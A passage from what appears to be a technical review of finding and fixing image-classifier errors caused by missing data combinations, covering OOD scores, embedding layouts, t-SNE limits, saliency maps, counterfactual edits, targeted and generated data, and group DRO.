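Each diagnosis is based on what the flagged pictures share with their neighbours and what kinds of pictures are missing. The cartoon dogs have large ears like the rabbits, which explains the wrong label. The classifier had not learned to ignore the exaggerated ears because it had no other cartoons to learn from. Accuracy rose from 79.6% to 89.1% as the team added pictures for the four gaps, which supports the diagnoses.

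The team then enlarged the test set to include 1,000 leopards, a class the classifier did not have. Accuracy dropped again, and the second expert found two dark regions with many leopards among the tigers. A tabby cat and a leopard may both have high OOD scores and lie among tigers, but the classifier must be improved to recognise the tabby and given a new label for the leopard. A person can quickly see this difference, but the score alone does not show it.

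This result is encouraging, but the study was not a strict test of the tool. The first expert had already described the white dogs among white cats in an interview that informed the tool's design, so finding them again was not much of a discovery. Chen and colleagues also had no comparison group. Someone with a plain list of the highest-scoring pictures might have noticed the cartoons and huskies too, although they would probably have taken longer to work out why the classifier got them wrong.

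The second case study involved two eye doctors and a model that detects retinal oedema, a build-up of fluid in the retina, in cross-sectional scans. The model was trained on 8,960 scans and tested on 1,920. One group of flagged scans showed small fluid-filled cavities but no obvious thickening of the retina. None of the similar training scans had that combination, and the saliency maps did not highlight the cavities. Another group had faint bright spots, which are supporting evidence for oedema, while the spots in the neighbouring training scans were all obvious.

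In a third group, the errors came from mislabelled training data. The scans in this group showed a detachment of the layer beneath the retina, and the model got some right and some wrong without any visible pattern. One doctor checked the nearest training scans and found that 3 of 16 had the wrong label. Other nearby scans were also mislabelled, so the doctors went through the whole training set. Adding more scans of this kind would not have corrected those labels, so it makes sense to check the neighbours' labels before collecting more data.

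### Five types of sample

After the case studies, Chen and colleagues sorted test samples into five types by classifier confidence and OOD score, but gave no numerical cut-offs. The examples here are from the running case of dark dogs and light cats.

| Type | Confidence | OOD score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable sample | high | low | Clear picture of a dark dog |
| Normal sample | fairly high | low | Dark dog at an awkward angle |
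| Boundary sample | low | low | Light cat half hidden behind a sofa |
| Known unknown | low | high | White dog labelled "cat" at 60% |
| Unknown unknown | high | high | White dog labelled "cat" at 96% |

On the grid, known unknowns and boundary samples are mixed together near the borders between classes. Unknown unknowns are surrounded by pictures classified correctly and with high confidence, so only their dark shade distinguishes them.

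The sorting works only if the score and the confidence come from different sources. If the OOD score were one minus the confidence, no picture could have high values for both, and the last type would always be empty. Chen and colleagues avoid this by taking their score from a separate ensemble.

The types also depend on how good that ensemble is. If all its members had learned the colour rule, the tool would sort a white dog under "reliable". A correctly classified picture can also end up among the unknown unknowns, because the sorting doesn't use the true label. The sorting is a sensible way to decide which pictures to inspect first, but someone should also inspect a few of the "reliable" ones.

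A nearest-neighbour layout can help even when the out-of-distribution score fails. If the embedding has discarded information about shape, no distance measured in it can flag a white dog, but a person who zooms in on the layout will see a dog surrounded by cats.

### How t-SNE can mislead

The layout is only as good as the plane that t-SNE produces. As the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) explains, two dimensions can't reproduce the distances in a high-dimensional embedding, so methods like t-SNE try to preserve neighbours instead. If d(i, j) is the distance between pictures i and j in the embedding, t-SNE gives picture j the following weight as a neighbour of picture i:

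p(j | i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σ(i)²) / Σ exp(−d(i, m)² / 2σ(i)²)

where the sum runs over all other pictures m. The value σ(i) adapts to each picture so that all pictures have roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. After averaging the weights in both directions, t-SNE moves the points on the plane until they have similar weights there.

Dividing by the sum removes information about how far away the neighbours are. Suppose a picture has two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 2. If these become 101 and 102, every term in the formula shrinks by the same factor, which cancels. The nearest neighbour is now about ten times as far away, but its weight is the same.

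Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a t-SNE plot does not reveal how well separated the original clusters are. Two datasets can give identical plots even if one has strong clusters and the other has almost none. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show extreme outliers. In a plot of a large dataset, the gap between one point and the rest can be at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however far away the original sample was. In their experiments, the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times that width. On 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the ordinary ones. Principal component analysis, an older method that projects data onto the directions in which they vary most, kept them mostly separate.

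A nearest-neighbour layout can place OOD pictures inside clusters of in-distribution ones. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and plotted its embeddings of CIFAR-10 photographs together with pictures of textures. Some textures landed inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and automobiles, although their original embeddings resembled both the photographs and other textures. To find such cases, they shift a picture's embedding by a moderate amount and measure how far its point in the layout moves. In the three clusters they examined, this score separated textures from photographs with an average AUROC of 0.75. Scoring a picture takes about half a second with their fastest method, so the score is better suited to checking a suspicious cluster than to continuous use.

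Placing a white dog in a cluster of white cats is partly an advantage for diagnosis, because the dog is most informatively compared with those cats. But users can be misled if they read more from the layout than which images are neighbours. Distances between clusters, or between a flagged image and its neighbours, mean little on the plane, and the grid removes them by making all cells the same size. A user should judge how unusual an image is from its OOD score, and look up its nearest training images in the original embedding before accepting a diagnosis.

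### Saliency maps and unknown shortcuts

Chen and colleagues tested their explanations with Grad-CAM, a saliency method that weights the network's internal feature maps by their influence on a class and combines them into a heat map over the picture. The map highlighted the whole body for the misclassified white dogs and black cats, but usually centred on the head for correctly classified dogs. For tabby cats labelled as tigers, it highlighted the stripes.

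A saliency map shows which part of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not which feature of that part mattered. If the map highlights a dog's body, the model could be using coat colour, fur texture or body shape. The maps work best when the shortcut has its own location. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a test in which a model learned to associate a white square in the corner with "automobile". On pictures with the square, a simple saliency map peaked there 96% of the time and Grad-CAM 100%. Coat colour has no separate location, because it covers the same pixels as the dog.

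Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case where the user does not know what to look for. They trained models on X-rays and dog photographs to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Saliency maps could reveal the tag and the stripes if the user already suspected them and chose pictures that contained them. The maps were much less reliable for the blur, and they also highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it.

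The team then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a shortcut was 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. With a warning, only one explanation method brought the median down to 2. That method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes.

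These results make the neighbours more important than the maps. The neighbours can suggest a feature nobody had thought of, such as coat colour, and a map can then provide some support for that explanation.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) calculates which parts of which training pictures most influenced a prediction. The method compares the weight changes that would reduce the network's error on a test picture with those that would reduce it on a training picture. If the two changes point in similar directions, the training picture supports the test picture's label, and a heat map shows which of its pixels matter most. The method exposed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary heat maps had missed. It could also add to the nearest-neighbour display, because the most similar training picture is not necessarily the most influential.

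### Editing the suspected feature

A more direct test is to change only the suspected feature and see whether the prediction changes. In the two-feature classifier, a white dog at (−3, 1) scores −0.8 and gets the label "cat". Recolouring it moves it to (3, 1), where it scores +1 and gets the label "dog". The shape stays the same, so colour must have caused the error. Changing a dark dog to white should have the opposite effect.

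Adebayo and colleagues use this idea to confirm that their models rely on a shortcut. They take pictures that lack the feature and that the model does not assign to the associated class, add the feature, and count how often the prediction switches to that class. They classify a model as relying on the feature if its prediction switches more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switches less than 10% of the time. Testing many pictures helps because a single switch could be an accident.

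Image editing software makes such tests practical for realistic photographs. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes a test of a model that estimates age from portraits. An editing program masked the area around the eyes and added glasses, and the change in the model's estimates revealed a spurious correlation.

The edit has to change one thing at a time, which automatic methods often fail to do. They search for a small change that alters the prediction, and if the classifier relies on several correlated features, the search tends to change them together. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a single edit by an existing method changed hair colour, gender and makeup. The paper proposes a method that avoids this by changing one concept at a time.

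Editing an image can also leave traces that affect the prediction. For the white dog, a useful control is to recolour the sofa behind it by the same amount. If this changes the label as often as recolouring the dog does, the classifier may be reacting to the editing. If it changes the label less often, the result still shows only that the classifier uses colour. Establishing that the training data have too few white dogs requires counting them.

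### Clearer grids and grouped flags

The original layout can scatter pictures with the same predicted class across the grid, which makes a group of similar errors harder to notice. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Cluster-Aware Grid Layout*, start from that layout and rearrange it in two stages. First they solve a new assignment problem in which moving picture i to cell j costs

λ × (distance from its original cell)² + (1 − λ) × (distance from the centre of its cluster)²

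Each cluster contains all the pictures with the same predicted class. The method adjusts λ automatically to balance the two terms, then swaps pictures along the borders between clusters to give the clusters more regular shapes.

People disagree about what makes a cluster's shape regular. In a study with 54 participants, 39 preferred measures based on a cluster's area and 15 preferred measures based on its outline, so the method supports both. Across 11 datasets, the area-based version increased how much of its convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that contains it) each cluster filled, from 67% to 91%. It kept pictures almost as close to their original neighbours as the original layout did, but took about 3 seconds to arrange a grid of 1,600 pictures, or 1.5 with a fixed λ, compared with 0.3 for the original layout.

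Zhou and colleagues asked an expert, one of the original tool's authors, to re-examine the animal pictures. The old layout had split the leopards that the classifier labelled as cats between three places, one of them near the rabbits. The new layout put them in a single group. The expert also found errors that the earlier analysis had missed, including many pictures that showed only part of an animal and were labelled "rabbit" by the classifier. The expert thought these errors were caused by a training picture that showed only rabbit hair. That is plausible, but nobody reported removing the picture and retraining the classifier to check.

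Grouping by predicted class pulls an unseen combination, such as a white dog that the model classifies as a cat, further into the cat region, whatever the dog looks like. The new layout is therefore better for finding groups of errors, but the neighbours in the embedding are better evidence of what caused them.

The best controlled evidence that grouping helps comes from a study on text data. *DeepLens* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that clusters flagged texts by topic, lists the most frequent words in each cluster and highlights important words in each text. Users can also compare flagged texts with familiar ones. In the study, 24 participants each did one task with the full tool and another with a version that lacked the clusters and highlighting, with up to 20 minutes for each task.

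With the full tool, participants correctly identified 3.54 types of OOD text on average, compared with 1.25 with the reduced version. They also reported fewer incorrect types, 0.52 compared with 1.64. The difference was largest in a task with ten unfamiliar topics, where they found 7 with the full tool and 2.3 with the reduced one. Almost all of them relied heavily on the clusters. However, Song and colleagues tested whether people could recognise new topics and sources, which is easier than working out that a classifier has confused colour with species. People also take in pictures faster than long texts, so the tool may help less with pictures.

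Other tools group pictures by the evidence the classifier used. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes SpRAy, which clusters the saliency maps of many pictures to find different decision strategies. *AttributionScanner* (2024) shows such groups as a mosaic and, when a user marks one group as suspicious, estimates which other groups may have the same problem. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) extends the approach to several shortcuts that appear in different places or only in some of the pictures.

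These tools save people from reading maps one at a time, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) replaces that reading with correlations computed over regions of the image. This could help with brain scans. Networks can predict a patient's sex from these scans, but clinicians generally can't identify the features involved. All four methods still start from maps of where the evidence is, so they would have trouble distinguishing a dog's colour from its shape.

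## Closing a gap by adding data

The obvious fix for a training set without white dogs is to add some. In the two-feature classifier, adding one white dog and one black cat was enough to change the weights from (0.3, 0.1) to (0, 1), so that a clear white dog scores +1 instead of −0.8.

Adding two pictures would not fix a real classifier, partly because a neural network can memorise them. Suppose every picture also has one detail of its own, such as a particular cushion, with a value of 3, the same as colour. The classifier can then fit the added white dog partly by its cushion. With one white dog and one black cat among thousands of ordinary pictures, the smallest weights that fit the training set are about 1/6 for colour, 1/2 for shape and 1/3 for the white dog's cushion. The white dog in the training set scores −0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 1, as required. A new white dog without the cushion scores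 −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, which favours neither dog nor cat.

Memorising takes more weights as the number of exceptions grows, because each exception needs its own. With ten white dogs and ten black cats, the colour weight falls to about 0.03, the shape weight rises to 0.9, and a new white dog scores 0.8.

Wrong labels also weaken the repair. Suppose 1% of the ordinary labels are wrong, but annotators mislabel three of the ten white dogs and three of the ten black cats. No weights can then fit all the labels. Fitting by logistic regression gives weights of about 0.62 for colour and 2.72 for shape, which make the model's confidence match the share of correct labels, 99% for ordinary pictures and 70% for the added ones. The model still labels a clear white dog correctly, but it labels one photographed from behind, with a shape value of 0.2, as a cat with 79% confidence.

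The share of added pictures matters too, because gradient descent learns the most common pattern first. In the two-feature example, the classifier labels white dogs correctly after the first step only if pictures with reversed colour make up more than 4/9 of the data. Below that share, it initially relies on colour, and further training corrects this only slowly.

### The retraining series

Chen and colleagues repaired their classifier for five kinds of animal in four rounds, one for each gap the expert had found on the grid. Before the first round, it classified 79.56% of the 12,282 test pictures correctly. The last column of the table gives the net increase in correctly classified test pictures per picture added.

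| Added pictures | Number | Accuracy afterwards | Gain in points | Test pictures corrected per added picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark cats (44) and light dogs (48) | 92 | 84.01% | 4.45 | 5.9 |
| Cartoon cats and dogs | 51 | 85.58% | 1.57 | 3.8 |
| Huskies | 400 | 88.23% | 2.65 | 0.8 |
| Tabby cats | 400 | 89.12% | 0.89 | 0.3 |
| All four | 943 | 89.12% | 9.56 | 1.2 |

The first 92 pictures increased the training set by only 1.5% but produced almost half the total gain. On average, each contributed about 22 times as much to the gain as a tabby picture. That ratio is only a rough guide to what to collect, since the first 50 tabby pictures may have produced most of the gain from all 400. The gain also depends on how many test pictures fall into each gap.

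Adding the 1,000 leopard pictures and other new pictures brought the test set to 19,413 pictures and lowered accuracy to 84.21%. A classifier without a leopard label gets every leopard wrong, which explains nearly all of the fall. When Chen and colleagues added 400 leopard pictures to the training data as a new class, accuracy rose to 89.71%, or about 1,070 more correct pictures. At most 1,000 of these can be leopards, so at least 70 show other animals.

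For the retinal scans, the doctors collected 57 examples of fluid-filled cavities without obvious thickening. Chen and colleagues turned these into 640 training images by data augmentation, which makes altered copies of an image. Accuracy rose from 90.47% to 93.02%. They then made 512 images from 63 scans with faint bright spots, and accuracy rose to 94.53%. On 1,920 test scans, the two gains amount to about 49 and 29 more scans classified correctly.

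### How far to trust the gains

The experts looked at the test set to choose which data to add, then measured the improvement on the same test set. This favours gaps that happen to be noticeable in those pictures, so accuracy on new pictures could be lower.

In the leopard example, the same classifier scored 89.12% on the original test set and 84.21% on the enlarged one. If the enlarged set kept the original pictures, we can calculate by subtraction that the classifier's accuracy on the 6,131 new pictures of the five old classes was about 88.1%, a check that Chen and colleagues did not make. The choice of additions therefore seems to have inflated the result by only about one point. But the new pictures may have come from the same sources as the old ones, in which case they would share gaps that a different source would expose.

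The order of the additions affects how much credit each one gets. Many huskies are partly white, so adding them first might have weakened the colour rule and reduced the gain from the light dogs. To divide the credit more fairly, one could train a classifier on each of the 16 possible selections of the four batches and average each batch's gain over all 24 orders.

A more serious omission is that Chen and colleagues do not report a control in which they added 943 random pictures instead. A model may do somewhat better when its training set is 15% larger, whatever the added pictures show. Other studies have included this control.

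*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) reports that adding 40,000 samples from places where an indoor robot tended to fail, such as featureless walls, cut its failure rate from 46% to 18%. Adding the same number of uniformly collected samples cut it to 34%, so more than 40% of the improvement came from having more data of any kind. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports that guided collection also beat random collection on CelebA, especially in worst-group accuracy. *HiBug2* (2025) reports the same result on three tasks, using a test set separate from the one used to find the errors.

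*Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) compared adding targeted images to the training data with adding random ones. Targeted images raised accuracy by up to 11.7 points, while random images lowered it in most scene types for two of the three detectors. But the random images came from two other datasets, one of which was not aerial, so the comparison is partly between relevant and irrelevant data.

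The strongest evidence against targeting comes from *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (Dobhal and Singh, 2026). They trained models to outline camouflaged animals and added 1,000 generated pictures, either at random or of the kinds the model was least certain about. All the models scored near 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over eight runs each, targeting gained 0.0024, well within the variation between runs. Targeting the clusters with the largest true errors, which no real user would know, gained 0.0008 over random choice.

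Dobhal and Singh also added a control that the other studies lack. A targeted selection differs from a random one in which clusters it favors and in how unevenly it samples from them, so they kept the unevenness but favored the wrong clusters. The resulting models did just as well as those trained on the targeted selection.

These results are compatible if added data help by supplying something the existing data lack. A model's uncertainty does not reliably show what is missing, since a model can be confident about white dogs even when its training data contain none.

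The source of the random pictures also matters. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, built a training set of simple shapes in which shape always went with horizontal position and most orientations were missing. Targeted additions raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. Adding the same number of pictures drawn at random from a balanced set with every combination raised it to 82.4%. Random collection is therefore a good choice if the source is balanced, but a team whose source rarely contains white dogs has to look for them.

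### More pictures or more combinations

The NIST and Virginia Tech study of skewed data found that adding data does not necessarily undo a skew. A controlled experiment in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) helps explain why. The experiment uses two attributes, such as colour and shape, with n values each, which form a grid of n² combinations. The training data contain k combinations for each value, so a network is trained on n × k cells of the grid and has to name both attributes in the other n × (n − k). The dogs and cats example has n = 2 and k = 1.

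With n = 3 and k = 1, each colour occurs with only one shape. Uselis and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 such pictures, and on up to 120,000 for two of the datasets. Even with four times as much data, accuracy on the unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 points lower than on the seen ones. This is to be expected, because a model cannot learn which attribute is which from such data, however much of it there is. A test on photographs of real objects is more informative because it used n = 3 and k = 2, where the attributes can be distinguished from the data. More pictures of the same combinations did not help there either.

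Training on more combinations of attributes improved accuracy on unseen combinations. On handwritten digits in ten colours, a network trained on each digit in four colours was 66.0% accurate on the unseen combinations. With eight colours per digit and the same total of 60,000 pictures, accuracy was 95.1%. Accuracy also rose when the attributes had more values.

The embeddings changed as the training data covered a larger share of the combinations. Below about 10% coverage, a classifier trained on the embeddings of all combinations could not reliably recover the attributes. Between 25% and 75%, it could recover them perfectly, but the original network was only 60–80% accurate on unseen combinations. Above 75%, the embeddings became nearly additive, and the network's accuracy passed 90% on most datasets.

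An embedding is additive if it is the sum of one vector for the colour and another for the shape. The embedding of an unseen combination then follows from the others by arithmetic:

light dog = dark dog + light cat − dark cat

In the two-feature example, this gives (3, 1) + (−3, −1) − (3, −1) = (−3, 1), which is the white dog.

Uselis and colleagues prove that if embeddings are exactly additive, two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to label every unseen combination correctly. With ten colours and ten shapes, a classifier trained on 20 combinations could label the other 80. For n colours and n shapes, the theorem also assumes balanced training data and vectors independent enough to span 2n − 1 dimensions, so that no colour vector is a mixture of shape vectors. To prove it, they average the embeddings for each of the 2n observed combinations and subtract the overall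 average. Each result is the sum of an unknown colour vector and an unknown shape vector, which gives 2n equations for 2n unknowns.

Contrary to the proof, these equations are not quite independent, since adding some vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape would leave all the sums unchanged. The theorem still holds because the centred vectors for each attribute must sum to zero, which supplies the missing equation. The dependence also makes one of the 2n cells redundant. For the pets, any three of the four groups are enough, as Mahajan and colleagues also found under their own assumption. In principle, someone who adds light dogs to the dark dogs and light cats does not also need dark cats.

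It would be unwise to rely on the theorem when training from scratch, because it needs additive embeddings, and in the experiments these appeared only after the network had been trained on most of the grid. Pretrained networks are better candidates, since their embeddings may already be partly additive. With two combinations per value and the method from the proof, the best pretrained model passed 90% on at least one attribute in every dataset. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but no model generalised perfectly.

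Uselis and colleagues also trained small neural classifiers on the frozen embeddings of pretrained networks. The table shows percentage accuracy on unseen combinations for a set of abstract drawn shapes. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2.

| Pretrained network | 25% of combinations seen | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 55 | 65 | 75 | 82 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 67 | 80 | 88 | 92 |
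| DINOv2 | 70 | 83 | 91 | 95 |
| CLIP | 64 | 74 | 79 | 84 |

Every network improved by 20 points or more as it saw more combinations, so pretraining reduces the need for varied data but does not remove it. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Uselis and colleagues used the test set to choose the best version of each model. They did this deliberately, to see how well the models could do, so the failures are more convincing evidence than the successes.

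### Generating the missing combinations

If photos of white dogs are hard to find, an image generator can make pictures of them. The generator has usually learned from a huge collection that includes white dogs, so its pictures bring in outside data. A generator trained without outside data helps less. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) tested generators trained only on the classifier's own training pictures. They helped most when a classifier could hardly tell their pictures from real ones, and traditional augmentation achieved most of the largest gains with the same amount of training.

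In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied the case closest to the dogs and cats, in which 99.9% of the training pictures follow the correlation. They adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to the style of each dataset. Where a group was almost absent, they adapted it on a related group, for example using pictures of blond women to generate pictures of blond men. They trained a classifier on equal numbers of generated pictures from every group, then retrained only its final layer on the real data.

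The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Group DRO is a training method that gives more weight to whichever group has the highest error.

| Method | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA, original | CelebA, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 | 29.0 | 47.8 | 31.7 |
| Group DRO, no generated pictures | 91.4 | 23.5 | 88.9 | 27.2 |
| Unadapted generator | 74.6 | 69.9 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
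| Adapted generator | 88.1 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 81.8 |

On the original datasets, generating pictures worked slightly less well than reweighting the real exceptions. When almost no exceptions remained, reweighting failed, but generation kept most of its accuracy. This is good evidence that generated pictures can fill a gap in the real data.

In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) cut out each bird in Waterbirds and used a generator to create four new backgrounds around it. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 92.5%. But they also used Group DRO, which reached 91.6% by itself, and an extra training stage that makes the network give a bird the same embedding on any background. Without that stage, accuracy was 89.6%. The new backgrounds therefore added little on this dataset. On MetaShift, a harder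 dataset, the full method reached 81.7%, compared with 67.1% for Group DRO.

Image generators have their own biases, and adding more generated images does not make up for them. In *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) added 229,000 generated images to NICO, a dataset of objects in unusual settings. Worst-group accuracy fell from 35.0% to 33.5% when the images came from a plain generator, but rose to 49.2% when they came from one adapted to the original photographs.

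A generator can also fail to produce the requested combination. More than half of the plain pictures of a "waterbird on land" that Basu and colleagues generated contained water, even when the prompt ruled it out. Liang and colleagues used a second network to discard such failures, which improved recognition of objects outside their usual context. Their generated pictures still introduced new associations, such as between wine glasses and dining tables.

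The same problems are more worrying in medical imaging. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), adding 40,000 generated images, balanced across patient groups, to a large real dataset improved the classifier's average and worst-group performance. Adding them to only 500 real images made the classifier worse. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) points out that the generator may have been trained on very few patients from a rare group, in which case its images are least reliable for the group where extra data is most needed.

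### How added data can create a new shortcut

Suppose a training set contains real pictures of dark dogs and light cats, and someone fills the gap by adding generated pictures of white dogs and black cats. Colour alone no longer predicts the class, but colour together with the source of the picture does, because the dark animals are dogs in the real pictures and cats in the generated ones.

In the two-feature example, this can cancel the benefit of the added data. Let the source be +1 for a real picture and −1 for a generated one. Suppose the network can detect the source from small artefacts and multiply it by colour. The product is 3 for every dog and −3 for every cat, as colour was before. The smallest weights are 0 for colour, 0.1 for shape and 0.3 for the product. A real white dog has a product of −3, so it scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and is classified as a cat, just as it was before the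 repair.

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) describe this problem in *From Fake to Real* and prove that no mixture of biased real data with generated data can remove the dependence completely. A classifier need not exploit this dependence, and generating some dark dogs and light cats too would make the product a less reliable guide. Their solution is to train first on balanced generated pictures and then on real ones. Basu and colleagues' results support using two stages. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 48.3% when they mixed the two sources in a single stage and 84.1% when they used two stages. On Waterbirds, it rose from 77.9% with one stage to 88.1% with two.

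Real images can cause the same problem if they come from a new source. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on chest X-rays from one hospital dataset and then added X-rays from a second. They tested on both, so the added data resembled part of the test set, but worst-group accuracy still fell in 47 of 108 settings (43%). When they kept the total number of X-rays constant, it fell in 51% of settings.

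The cause was usually that the disease was more common at one hospital than the other. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the X-rays in one dataset and 1.3% in another, so a classifier can use the hospital to help predict the label. In 37 of the 47 settings, accuracy rose for the groups where this shortcut gives the right label and fell for those where it gives the wrong one. Removing X-rays until both hospitals had the same disease rate often helped, but sometimes it left the classifier worse than one trained on a single hospital. Compton and colleagues' classifiers were already weak on the worst groups, so the exact percentages may not carry over to better classifiers.

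Careless collection can also add wrong labels. In *Data-Centric Debugging* (2022), adding an entire pool of images with unreliable labels lowered accuracy by 13.67%. The method therefore selects only images that resemble known failures.

### A procedure for adding data

Sarkar's experiments used one set of pictures to find the gaps and another for the final test. The following procedure extends that design to a real collection, such as the pet pictures.

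1. **Set aside two labelled samples from actual use.** Use the first to find gaps and do not look at the second until the end. Each important combination needs enough pictures in the final test. With 100 white dogs, the margin of error on their accuracy can be as much as 10 percentage points either way, and with 400 it is about 5.
2. **Remove duplicates.** Dobhal and Singh found that 50 of the 76 pictures in a standard test set were copies of training pictures. The usual check had found none, because someone had saved the copies in a different format. A search for near-identical embeddings can catch these, with a person confirming the matches.
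3. **Choose combinations before quantities.** List the missing combinations that occur in use, and check the labels of similar training pictures first. Start with a small batch for each gap, and vary breed, pose and background within it so that the white dogs are not all poodles on the same sofa.
4. **Break the link between source and class.** If the white dogs come from a new website, take some dark dogs and cats of both colours from it too. Do the same with generated pictures, or train on them in a separate stage.
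5. **Train a control.** Compare the targeted additions with an equal number of random pictures from the usual source, and repeat each training run several times. Dobhal and Singh accepted a difference only if it was more than twice the standard deviation between runs and had the same sign in every run. When they went from three runs to eight, the apparent advantage of targeting halved.
6. **Test once on the second sample.** Report the accuracy for each combination as well as the average, since a gain on white dogs can hide a loss on light cats. If the result leads to another round of additions, that sample has become part of the search for gaps, and the next test needs new pictures.

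## Changing the model, and how that differs from adding data

A picture of a white dog labelled "dog" is evidence that colour does not define the class. A team without such pictures can still make its classifier ignore colour, but it then has to assume that colour doesn't matter. Most changes to a model or its training depend on an assumption like this, and they fail if the assumption is false.

In the two-feature classifier, ordinary training gives maximum-margin weights of (0.3, 0.1), which label a white dog "cat". Weighting some training pictures more heavily doesn't change this, because every dark dog and light cat pushes the weights in the same direction, and a heavier picture only makes the training step longer. The team has no pictures of white dogs to weight more heavily. Deleting the colour feature fixes the error without new pictures, since the weights become (0, 1) and the white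 dog scores +1. But deleting shape instead gives (1/3, 0), which fits the training data just as well and labels every white dog a cat. The team can choose correctly only if it already knows that colour is the shortcut.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) points out that no method can identify the shortcut from the training data alone, because two different causal explanations can produce exactly the same data but imply that different features will stay reliable. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also notes that many methods for suppressing shortcuts require prior knowledge of them.

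### Reweighting and group robust training

Reweighting can help once the training data contain a few exceptions. It multiplies each picture's error by a weight, usually chosen so that every combination of class and confounded feature counts equally. When only 5% of the training pictures are white dogs and black cats, ordinary gradient descent first moves mostly in the colour direction. With equal weight on each group, the colour parts cancel and the first step goes in the direction (0, 1), so reweighting removes the statistical skew immediately.

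The geometric skew, which comes from difficult pictures in the common groups, remains. The maximum-margin solution depends on which pictures are in the training set, and counting a picture ten times does not change it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues proved this for a broad class of methods in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022). If a linear classifier trains until its error approaches zero, and every picture keeps some weight, reweighted and ordinary training end at the same maximum-margin solution. They proved a similar result for very wide neural networks that predict a number instead of a class.

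Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. If L(g) is the average error on the training pictures in group g, it looks for the model that minimises

max L(g)

where the maximum is over the groups. In practice, it gives each group a weight w(g) and updates it at every step:

w(g) ← w(g) × exp(ν × L(g))

It then rescales the weights to add up to one. The groups with the highest error gain influence, and ν sets how quickly.

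Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that this worked well only if they stopped the network from fitting its training data perfectly. The table gives their worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Setting | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
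| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With the usual settings, the network fits every training picture, so no group has a high error for group DRO to reduce. With a strong penalty or early stopping, the network gets some training pictures wrong. Under ordinary training these are the exceptions, while group DRO keeps the error on the exceptions lower. In Zhai and colleagues' theory, too, a penalty makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to reduce training performance. The theory also assumes unlimited training, whereas actual training is limited, which may be why group DRO still gained 17 points on Waterbirds with the usual settings.

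Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture and at least some pictures in each group, because an empty group has no average error to reduce. A nearly empty group is also a problem, since group DRO did worse than ordinary training when Basu and colleagues cut the exceptions to 0.1%.

The list of groups can also be incomplete. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that at least one group is always risky to leave out. Without it, either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some optimal solution for those groups does worse than ordinary training on the missing one. A team that lists colour but forgets background has no guarantee about background, though not every omission does harm.

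### Finding the exceptions without group labels

Labelling the background or coat colour of every picture is expensive, so several methods estimate which pictures are exceptions. Older methods select the pictures that a partly trained network gets wrong. This depends on stopping training at the right time, and researchers usually chose that time using the group labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

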